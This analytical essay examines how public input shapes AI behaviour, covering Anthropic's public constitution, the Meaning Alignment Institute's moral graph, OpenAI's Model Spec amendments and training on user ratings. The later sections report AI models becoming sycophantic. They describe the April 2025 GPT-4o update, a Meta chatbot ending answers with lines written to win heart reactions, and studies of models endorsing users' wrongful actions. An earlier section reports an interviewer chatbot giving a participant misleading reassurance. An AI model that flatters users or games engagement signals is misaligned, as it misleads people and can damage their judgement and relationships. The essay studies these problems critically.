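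These conversations evidently produce ideas that a vote on short statements would not. But the participants are mostly experts and community leaders, Anthropic chooses whom to invite, and no rule determines how their views affect the constitution. The company only hopes that the talks might inform it. OpenAI, meanwhile, has used rankings by members of the public to amend its rules for ChatGPT. McMullan and Frazier (2026) point out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that a law requiring particular values would be difficult to pass in the United States, because regulating the contents of such documents raises First Amendment problems.

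### Can the public be wrong?

Even a flawless vote might produce bad principles. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that a fair process does not guarantee a good result, and that majorities have often supported discrimination. They cite surveys in which most people in many countries reject homosexuality, and an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child's upbringing requires physical punishment. A chatbot that faithfully represented such views would help to perpetuate them.

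They want developers to train for competence within limits that no vote can remove, such as factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. People's preferences would still decide matters of style and genuine trade-offs, such as growth versus conservation. They don't think better procedures are enough, because a fair negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values.

The reply from legitimacy, which Huang and colleagues take from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, starts from the fact that people disagree about morality and no one can prove the others wrong. Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that are widely considered fair, through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who dislike the outcome may then still accept it. A company that imposes its own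 principles can't expect the same acceptance, even if its principles are better.

Kazeev and Phan are surely right that votes don't change facts. The model's claim to be getting smarter is a small example of a popular principle leading to a misleading answer. But the limits they propose need interpretation too, since somebody has to decide, for instance, when an omission becomes dishonest. They also accept that any defence of these limits comes from a particular tradition. They suggest publishing the limits with reasons and letting affected communities challenge them, which gives the public a role again.

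The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. The 2023 participants asked for truthful, honest and law-abiding answers, so their list includes much of what Kazeev and Phan would put beyond a vote. A public with different views, or a lower cut-off, might have produced a list that conflicted more with theirs.

The reply from legitimacy also has a weakness here, because it relies on the losing side accepting the result. Some participants wanted individual liberty to come before collective welfare, but the constitution included no principle on the subject, and nobody asked them whether they thought that was fair.

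## Interviews about values combined into a ranked graph (the moral graph)

Anthropic's public vote produced 75 principles but didn't establish which of them matters most in a given conversation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make a more basic criticism of such votes in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They argue that statements like "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice" mix goals with policies, and that two people who agree with the same statement may understand it quite differently.

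Their alternative comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that the institute won one of ten $100,000 grants for democratic ways to set rules for AI. Lowe worked at OpenAI for most of the project. A chatbot interviews people one at a time and writes each person's value on a card. Participants then judge which values are wiser, and these judgments link the cards into a network called a moral graph. Developers could use the graph in training instead of a constitution.

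### What goes on a card

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as the criteria people use to make choices, except the practical ones. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Opening hours are a practical matter, but the wish for intimacy counts as a value because it reflects something the person cherishes.

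A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of what someone with that value pays attention to when choosing. The list matters most because two people who both say they value honesty get different cards if one watches for ways their words could mislead and the other checks how strong the evidence is.

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent whose ten-year-old plays on the computer instead of doing homework asks how to make the child behave. In the third, a user asks which weapons the rioters of January 6 used. The interviewer, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, asked what a good answer should take into account. If someone replied with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protects, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired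 for doing so.

The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, who could ask for changes. When GPT-4 judged that a new card meant the same as an existing one, the participant received the existing card instead. This left 85 cards from interviews with 500 people, and 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

### From stories to a ranking

GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who used to make choices based on one value and now makes them based on another. Each participant judged three stories, saying whether the person had become wiser rather than which card they liked better.

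In the moral graph, one value is wiser than another in a given context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other, because it clarifies what the other was about or balances it with something else that matters. In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that the point was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better route to it. If most participants agree that the person in a story became wiser, and few think the opposite, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and label it with the context.

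Suppose 20 people judge each of four stories about the child who won't do homework. The Inspiring Discipline and Igniting Curiosity cards are real, but the other two cards and all the votes are invented.

| Old value → new value | Wiser | Not wiser | Not sure | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspiring Discipline → Igniting Curiosity | 15 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Clear Rules → Igniting Curiosity | 14 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
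| Igniting Curiosity → Joining In | 13 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Clear Rules → Inspiring Discipline | 9 | 8 | 3 | No |

The researchers rank the cards with PageRank, the algorithm that made Google's search engine famous. It ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. In a simple version, every card starts with 1 point and also receives 85% of the score of each card that points to it. (A card with several outgoing arrows would split that 85% between them.)

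- Clear Rules: 1
- Inspiring Discipline: 1
- Igniting Curiosity: 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7
- Joining In: 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 = 3.3

Joining In wins with 13 votes, although Igniting Curiosity got 29. The people who preferred curiosity to discipline have in effect supported Joining In, which they may never have seen. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023) argues that if Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice has accepted Betty's judgment and Alice's vote can count for Carla's value too. But Alice might like Betty's value and still think Betty is wrong to consider Carla's wiser.

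The ranking also depends on the 85%. If cards passed on only 40% of their score, Igniting Curiosity would rank above Joining In, by 1.8 to 1.72. The institute proposed a similar setting for how far to follow the arrows, and acknowledged that following them further might reduce democratic legitimacy.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that this ranking brings out expertise. Among 60 people who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common card was Informed Autonomy. As more people took part, this card rose to the top of the PageRank results but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is the effect they wanted, but the example involves only one card, which came from about 13 of those conversations.

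### What 500 Americans thought of it

The participants matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. They produced a graph with 100 arrows, and 89.1% of them felt well represented.

To test fairness, the researchers showed participants their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their card had ended up in a fair position. The paper's summary describes this as 89% finding the whole graph fair even if their value didn't win, and an appendix describes it as people endorsing the winning card ahead of their own. Both claims are stronger than the question supports, since someone can accept a lower position as fair and still prefer their own card.

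The researchers also ran two votes on Polis, the website Anthropic had used, with 300 people in each. Participants rated the moral graph higher than Polis on every relevant question. Some of the difference may come from spending a quarter of an hour with an attentive interviewer, regardless of how the answers are used.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023) reports that Republicans and Democrats submitted somewhat different values, but that in many cases a Republican backed one card, a Democrat backed another, and both judged a third card wiser. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes to assess, the institute dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction.

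This is weaker than it sounds, because each of those cases needs only one Republican and one Democrat. Five hundred people judging three stories each cast 1,500 votes, an average of at most 15 per arrow. Splitting 15 votes by party leaves too few to show that most members of either party agree. Participants also never said whether they would accept the same answer to the girl's question.

### Why values might agree more than opinions

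The institute thinks much disagreement about values is an illusion. People state a rule or slogan, but their opponents often share the concern behind it. Someone who wants the girl to talk to her religious leader may think she needs a wise mentor, and someone who says "her body, her choice" may mean that people have to live with their own decisions. Other conflicts disappear because the values suit different situations, or because a third value balances the two. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later account of the method, contrasts this approach with voting, which treats values as competing preferences.

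Some of the agreement this method finds comes from how it defines a value. It doesn't count "white supremacy" as a value, so the interviewer looks for a more relatable motive, such as protecting one's community. The institute also designed several steps to filter out disputes that one side must lose. Two people can share a values card about protecting their community and still want opposite things, because each thinks the other's community is the threat.

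A more recent study gives reason to doubt the institute's optimism. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave, from a survey covering 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other request reached 25%. But those who explained what they meant by truth disagreed. Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves, others wanted expert consensus or reliable sources, and a few wanted unpopular claims without "political correctness".

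Klingefjord and colleagues could fairly reply that this is why they use cards instead of single words. But spelling out "truthfulness" reveals more disagreement, although the institute expected it to reveal less. A third card might reconcile some of these views, for instance by following the experts where they agree and presenting several views where they don't. That card wouldn't satisfy someone who distrusts the experts precisely when they agree. In one conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, a user treated accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

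Other requests conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, sometimes as censorship. A setting that each user controls could resolve much of the disagreement about human-like behaviour, but it would help less with restrictions meant to protect other people.

The study shows that shared words are poor evidence of shared values. It doesn't refute the institute, because its participants wrote about 40 words each and nobody asked them follow-up questions, so whether interviews would bring these people together is still an open question. The percentages are rough, because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately.

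### Does the interviewer steer people?

The institute warned that the chatbot could be "leading the witness" by giving people cards that don't represent their true position. Klingefjord and colleagues published a transcript that shows how this can happen. A participant who called abortion murder received a card called Religious Adherence, under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was personal to her and wouldn't guide its conversations with everyone. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the transcript shows no change to its wording.

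That reassurance was misleading, because the project aimed to train one model for everybody. Her belief that only one religion is true had become a card about respecting each user's religion, which is close to the opposite. The institute regards such wording as an advantage because it helps people with different ideologies embrace the same card, but in this case it hid the conflict.

One example can't show how often this happens. Participants who began with ideological answers felt as well represented as the others, but they had only the chatbot's card to judge. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared two charts of their values without knowing where each came from, and 75% preferred the one based on a questionnaire to the one a language model had inferred from their chats. A similar blind test would check the cards better than asking participants whether they felt represented.

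The cards may also be too general. When participants chose which values were wise for their question, they picked cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other two questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards are vague enough to suit questions about abortion, unfinished homework or a riot.

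Even a neutral interviewer may influence what people report. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise people facing dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text, these participants shifted moderately towards personal interests over social ones. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, but the moral graph records people's values before any such effect would have faded. However, participants' values did not become detectably more alike, so this effect alone would not explain the agreement in the graph.

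The stories are a bigger concern, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. An obvious check would be to give half the participants the reverse story, in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline, and see whether they reject it. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such test, though they accept that a convincing story might sway people. A reader replying to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post announcing the work, rightly asked what happens to the results when the process changes.

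It is also unclear how well a card predicts what its owner would decide. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for an hour each, then used another model to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. The second model got 40.0% right with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Those interviews covered people's lives in general, so a card about one question may do better. Researchers could test this by asking participants to choose between chatbot answers and checking whether their cards predict their choices.

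### A graph without a model

Klingefjord and colleagues leave training to future work but describe how it could be done. A language model would identify the context of a conversation and look up the highest-ranked card for that context. Training would work much as it does with a constitution, except that people or another model would rate answers against that card. Users could see which card had shaped an answer and trace the card back to the participants' votes, which neither a reward model nor Anthropic's public constitution allows.

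So far the researchers have only shown GPT-4 using the cards as instructions in a sample conversation. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) marks which value inspired each part of its answer, but it was trained on synthetic conversations, not the public's graph. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for this next step, Klingefjord promised an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper. The final report on that grant contains no results, and according to the model's page, no paper accompanies it.

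So nobody has shown that a model trained on the public's graph behaves better, or that participants would endorse it. The method is also untested outside the United States. The researchers did not interview the same people again to see whether their values had changed. That matters because many of OpenAI's grant teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day.

The institute planned to repeat the process. Users would report bad answers and say which values they wished the model had used, and the graph and the model would change in response. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has real consequences that some people dislike.

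## Public rankings used to amend OpenAI's Model Spec

The moral graph never guided a working model, but OpenAI later used public rankings to change its written rules for ChatGPT. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about 1,000 people to rank chatbot answers, looked for conflicts between their rankings and its rules, and amended some of the rules. The public's answers could therefore affect ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

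### What the Model Spec is

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. The company published the first version in 2024 and has revised it several times. Many of its rules come with a short example of a good answer and a bad one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the case of someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first making the user justify the idea ethically.

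OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override the root rules, so the model should always refuse to help a user make a bomb. System rules also come only from OpenAI, but the company can vary them, for example with a user's age. Instructions from developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, rank next, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and a user can override them by implication. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

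These levels also affect how much the public can change. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt proposed changes to higher-level rules.

OpenAI argues that a short instruction like "be helpful and safe" isn't enough even for a capable model, because people disagree about what it means and intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make. With no other rule, the model would make those decisions, and people would have nothing specific to argue about. This is a good case for having a Spec, and it also explains why a Spec suits public participation, since people can propose changes to individual sentences.

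Changing a sentence in the Spec doesn't immediately change the chatbot, though. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead and trains its models towards it. The company accepts that the models don't yet follow it fully.

### Ranking answers instead of reading rules

OpenAI had already run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which influenced some of the changes described in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). For the August exercise, it recruited people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. They all had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

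The researchers did not ask participants to read the Spec. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which the researchers had picked because people might reasonably want different answers. One prompt, which appears in *Collective Alignment*, Longterm Wiki's partial copy of OpenAI's post, was a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. The researchers generated three of the four answers to each prompt to cover a range of realistic opinions about how to respond. The fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

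Participants ranked the four answers and explained why. They also scored rubrics, which are criteria for judging an answer, and wrote some of their own. A ranking of four answers gives researchers six pairwise comparisons instead of one, and the explanations record people's reasons.

Judging real answers also avoids a problem with Anthropic's public vote, where people backed the "least scary" response without seeing what it would lead to. OpenAI's participants would have seen a refusal to tell a scary story and could have ranked it last. But they saw only cases other people had chosen, so they had little chance to object to a rule that none of the prompts tested.

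### A model that ranks by the rules

To compare participants' rankings with the Spec, the researchers had a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before answering, rank the same four answers according to the Spec. They called it the Model Spec Ranker. The rankings from the version built on OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time.

OpenAI probably counted pairs of answers, in which case a random ranking would have scored 50% and 80% is a good result. But it doesn't mean that people endorsed 80% of the Spec, which they hadn't read. The figure also depends on which answers were ranked, because people easily agree that a useless one should come last. And no single ranking could have matched all the participants, since they disagreed with each other.

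OpenAI also points out that although the ranker was instructed to apply only the Spec, its earlier training had included data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences. Running the ranker without the Spec would be a simple way to find out how much.

Agreement also varied widely between subjects. GPT-5 Thinking graded each conversation's relevance to each section of the Spec, and the researchers calculated agreement for a section from the conversations most relevant to it. People and the ranker agreed strongly on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

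### Two ways to write an amendment

The researchers tried two methods of turning these disagreements into new rules. In the fully automated loop, a reasoning model proposes a change and the ranker tests it. In the human-first loop, a researcher proposes the change and a reasoning model checks it against participants' reasons.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a user asks for this week's horoscope for Leo, and there are four answers:

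- A is a cheerful horoscope.
- B is the same horoscope with a note that astrology has no scientific support.
- C describes what astrologers believe about Leos but predicts nothing.
- D declines and explains why astrology is wrong.

Seven out of ten participants rank the four responses A, B, C, D, and the other three rank them B, C, A, D. The ranker also chooses B, C, A, D, because a rule in this imaginary Spec requires the model to correct unsupported claims. Each of the seven agrees with the ranker on four of the six pairs of responses, and each of the three agrees on all six. Overall, participants agree with the ranker on 46 of 60 comparisons, or 77%.

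In the automated loop, a reasoning model analyses the disagreement and proposes a rule that the model should write horoscopes without a disclaimer. With this rule added, the ranker now orders the answers A, B, C, D. This order matches the seven on every pair and the three on four pairs each. Agreement rises to 54 out of 60, or 90%, so the loop keeps the proposal.

In the human-first loop, a researcher reads the rankings and explanations and notices that several people called horoscopes harmless fun. One added that she would want a warning if somebody were about to quit their job because of a horoscope. The researcher proposes that the model should play along unless the user seems likely to act on the horoscope. A reasoning model then compares this proposal with the ten explanations and classifies five as supporting it, one as contradicting it and four as irrelevant.

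The researcher's rule is better because it covers the case where a horoscope could do harm. The automated loop had the same explanations and could have proposed the same exception, but the exception wouldn't have improved its test score because no prompt involved anyone quitting a job. However, the check on the researcher's rule shows only that the rule fits what people wrote, not that a model following it would choose the answers they prefer. Using both tests on every proposal seems an obvious improvement.

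OpenAI saw a similar difference in practice. In one conversation, the human-first loop identified that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated loop missed. But a researcher couldn't read everything with many more participants. OpenAI also compared two automated versions, one that looked for broad patterns in large batches of conversations and another that examined one conversation at a time. They produced many of the same proposals, which is mildly reassuring, although both relied on the ranker to identify the disagreements.

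That reliance is a weakness because the results can change depending on which model does the ranking. OpenAI's example is a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Under this rule, one ranker might favour a wholehearted essay for the user's side, while another might favour an essay that mentions objections. In the horoscope case, a ranker that applied the original rule more loosely might have put A first from the start. There would then have been no apparent conflict with the seven participants, and the rule would not have been amended.

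Neither loop helps the three people who wanted the disclaimer. OpenAI focused on preferences that most participants shared and left disagreements to future work, which might offer several sets of defaults for people with different values. That would suit horoscopes, where each user could choose, but it would help less with political persuasion, because the people who receive a message don't choose the sender's settings.

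### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and made the final decisions. It distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec already intended but expressed poorly. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it didn't.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
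|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted | It clarifies an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused for now | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fits the company's earlier intentions, but safeguards need more research and product work |

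The adopted change is modest. The old rule allowed "general" persuasive political content, which left some doubt about whether the model could write a speech for a named candidate. The new wording allows this, as long as the speech doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI adopted other changes too, so this one may not be typical.

The other two decisions, on political targeting and erotica, are more revealing because they went against what many participants wanted. OpenAI's reason on political targeting is strong, because someone who ranks a single tailored letter can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. OpenAI acknowledges that its study recorded individual preferences about particular prompts and didn't ask people to consider such wider effects. Participants could also approve of erotica without considering how to keep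 it away from children.

The refusal was consistent with OpenAI's other rules. The Spec's most basic commitments already ruled out using the models for large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning also forbid messages tailored to individual voters or segments of voters, even if a person reviews each message before sending it.

Still, OpenAI could have explained the danger to the participants and asked them again. Some would probably have changed their minds. If most hadn't, the company would at least have known that it was overruling a considered opinion. The food charity's participants had this kind of chance to reconsider.

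Participants in OpenAI's exercise never saw the amendments the company adopted. OpenAI admits that it may have misread their intentions, and that it could only be sure by asking them about each change and its effects on the model. The exercise therefore shows only that a researcher or a model judged the new wording to fit the participants' earlier rankings and reasons, not that the participants endorse it.

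It is also unclear how much public support a proposal needed. Anthropic's researchers had a numerical cut-off, but OpenAI's reviewers weighed the crowd's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. These considerations are sensible, but an outsider can't work out how much each one counted.

The company's own interests presumably mattered too. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Allowing erotica could embarrass the company even if it did not harm users, and participants cannot tell which of these concerns delayed the change.

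### What happened to the amendments

OpenAI released the amended Spec on 12 September 2025. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits several improvements to the public exercise but doesn't identify which sentences changed as a result. The same update renamed the top level of authority from "platform" to "root" and added rules for models that take actions on a user's behalf. Since the Spec is open-source and has a public changelog, a determined participant could compare the old and new versions.

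It is much harder for participants to trace their own influence, because each ranking passed through an automated ranker, a proposal and a private review before it could affect a sentence of the Model Spec. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of the work. It wanted to make its decisions about model behaviour more legitimate, but people may find a process with so many automated steps hard to interpret. The company also published the participants' answers, so outside researchers can repeat the analysis with a different ranker, though this is less useful to participants who just want to know whether their opinion counted.

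Even a participant who found the right sentence wouldn't know whether ChatGPT had changed. OpenAI described the amendments before they took effect, so its results cover the ranker's behaviour, not the chatbot's. In March 2026 it released test prompts that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models score higher on these tests, partly because older models are judged by rules written after their release. Such tests could check whether ChatGPT follows the amended rule on political content, but not whether participants like its new answers.

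There is no sign that OpenAI repeated the exercise in 2026. It kept changing the Spec for other reasons, adding guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot in October 2025 and principles for teenage users that December. An update in August 2026 covered teenagers again, along with questions based on false premises. The release notes for these updates don't mention any new public rankings.

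In its March account of how it revises the Spec, OpenAI calls collective alignment a continuing investment, but most changes come instead from public complaints and confusions, problems that staff notice during development, new policies, and new products. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and people from across the company approve the final version. The public can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but the process doesn't require the company to consult a representative group or return to the people it consulted before.

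OpenAI's largest recent revision of the Model Spec came in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the previous one and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. The most basic commitments are unchanged, and the levels of authority are essentially the same.

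OpenAI did remove or lower the level of some rules, however. It largely removed the old Spec's sections instructing the model to love humanity and be curious, as part of a cut in "style guidance". Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is hardly a matter of style. The company also moved its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the root level to the user level. There is no indication that either change reversed something the public had asked for. But amendments that came from the public have no special protection, and OpenAI could remove them in the same way.

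The new version may also make this kind of participation less effective. OpenAI wants its models to use more judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Changing the rule on horoscopes has a fairly predictable effect if a model follows detailed rules closely, but the effect is harder to predict if the model uses its own judgement about what the user would want.

One of the Spec's basic commitments is that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used" and of how its behaviour is shaped. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, when OpenAI released the October version, it described a narrower arrangement in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

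## Mass ratings as a training signal: ChatGPT's thumbs and the chatbot leaderboard

OpenAI's public exercise involved about 1,000 people, but anyone who uses ChatGPT can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They can click in a second, without giving a reason or hearing anyone else's view, and they never learn what their click did. That April, OpenAI gave these clicks a larger role in training and had to withdraw the resulting model within days.

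### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already updated the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, several times before the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with that update. During training, several reward signals score each answer, for instance on whether it is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed ChatGPT's memory and used more recent data.

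Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The new model also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

A new signal can do this without anyone asking for flattery. In a hypothetical example, a user wants to put all their savings into a café and asks the model about the plan. One answer points out the risks, and the other calls the plan brave.

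| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 10% | Total if thumbs count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Flattering | 7 | 9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

The main signal always scores the candid answer higher, but training favours the flattering one once thumbs count for more than 20%. OpenAI did not give its actual weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the flattery came from the thumbs.

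Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are tests without live users, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, and the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

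OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

So users' feedback helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. The A/B test had counted clicks, comparisons and usage, and those totals don't distinguish flattered users from well-advised ones, whereas users can explain what is wrong in a written complaint.

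OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can now block a launch even if users' ratings are good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and announce even subtle changes. These rules seem sensible, but they reduce lay influence, because a few employees' misgivings can now outweigh the approval of everyone in a trial. OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily and explore "democratic feedback". Its public ranking exercise followed that August.

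### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

Meta has published a more controlled test of the same idea, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the heart reactions that people can leave on answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would get one, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

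They trained three versions that differed only in how much the hearts counted. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight produced 9.7% more hearts than no weight, and a weight three times as large produced 28% more. The helpfulness score fell further with the larger weight, and safety fell with both. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

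If users normally leave one heart per thousand answers, a 28% increase adds about 28 hearts per 100,000 answers. The training that produced this increase made the chatbot's tone more "bubbly" for everyone, including the vast majority of users who never leave a reaction.

When heart reactions were given too much weight in training, the model also learned to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so these lines prompted hearts without making the answers better.

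Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Checking hearts against later use is better than just counting clicks, but people can keep returning to something they wish they used less.

### Why a good rating isn't endorsement

Most ratings come before the user has acted on the answer. Suppose someone asks whether to send their sister an angry message, and the chatbot says the anger is justified. They click thumbs-up and send the message, and a month later the sister still isn't speaking to them. The thumbs-up stays in the data as approval, and the sister, who might have rated the advice differently, had no way to rate it.

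*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models with people who had answered the same requests for personal advice, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

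The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an answer that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got the supportive AI with those who got the critical one.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
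|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |

People were as likely to mention the supportive chatbot's objectivity as the critical one's. This makes training on ratings worrying, because users can't mark a model down for flattery they haven't noticed.

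The live experiment has a weakness, though. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified, whatever the user described, and the conflicts were deliberately ambiguous. Participants could dislike this chatbot without wanting flattery. The imagined disputes are a fairer test, since the forum had agreed that the writer was at fault. After the live experiment, the researchers told participants which kind of chatbot they'd had. Asking them to rate it again then would have been a good test of endorsement.

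*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this weakness by comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. The harm in its title builds up over time and affects people's relationships with each other, so rating a single answer would not capture it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" version and two versions that flattered users to different degrees. On average, people rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. The ordinary version also scored higher than the flattering ones on both measures. People therefore seem to have disliked the objective version's coldness more than they wanted extra flattery, although Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary chatbots already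 flatter quite a lot. People exchanged about as many messages with each version, so a developer who only counted messages would have missed the difference in ratings.

There is also evidence that too much flattery can lower ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering. Quality ratings rose as answers became neutral or supportive, then fell once they became flattering. Perceived warmth also peaked at the supportive level. Training on ratings may therefore improve a cold model at first but then make it too flattering, especially if the reward model has seen few extremely flattering answers.

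### Choosing versions by what users do

Users can also influence which version of a model is chosen without rating anything. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. After the public launch in July 2024, the company tested each new version for a week, typically on 10% of users, and compared how many people chatted and how much they used the product. Seven of the eight versions released after launch did better than the one before. The best raised the number of people chatting by 8.8%, and another raised the amount of use by up to 19.4%.

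Version 12 was the exception. A reward model scored its answers above its predecessor's 71% of the time, but usage fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on the reward model's errors. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

They also became cautious about thumbs. Users' reactions were so noisy that the company took its main reward from trained annotators and used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted replies only to help select training examples. Meta's two projects therefore used such signals differently, and Nie and colleagues regard training directly on them as an open problem.

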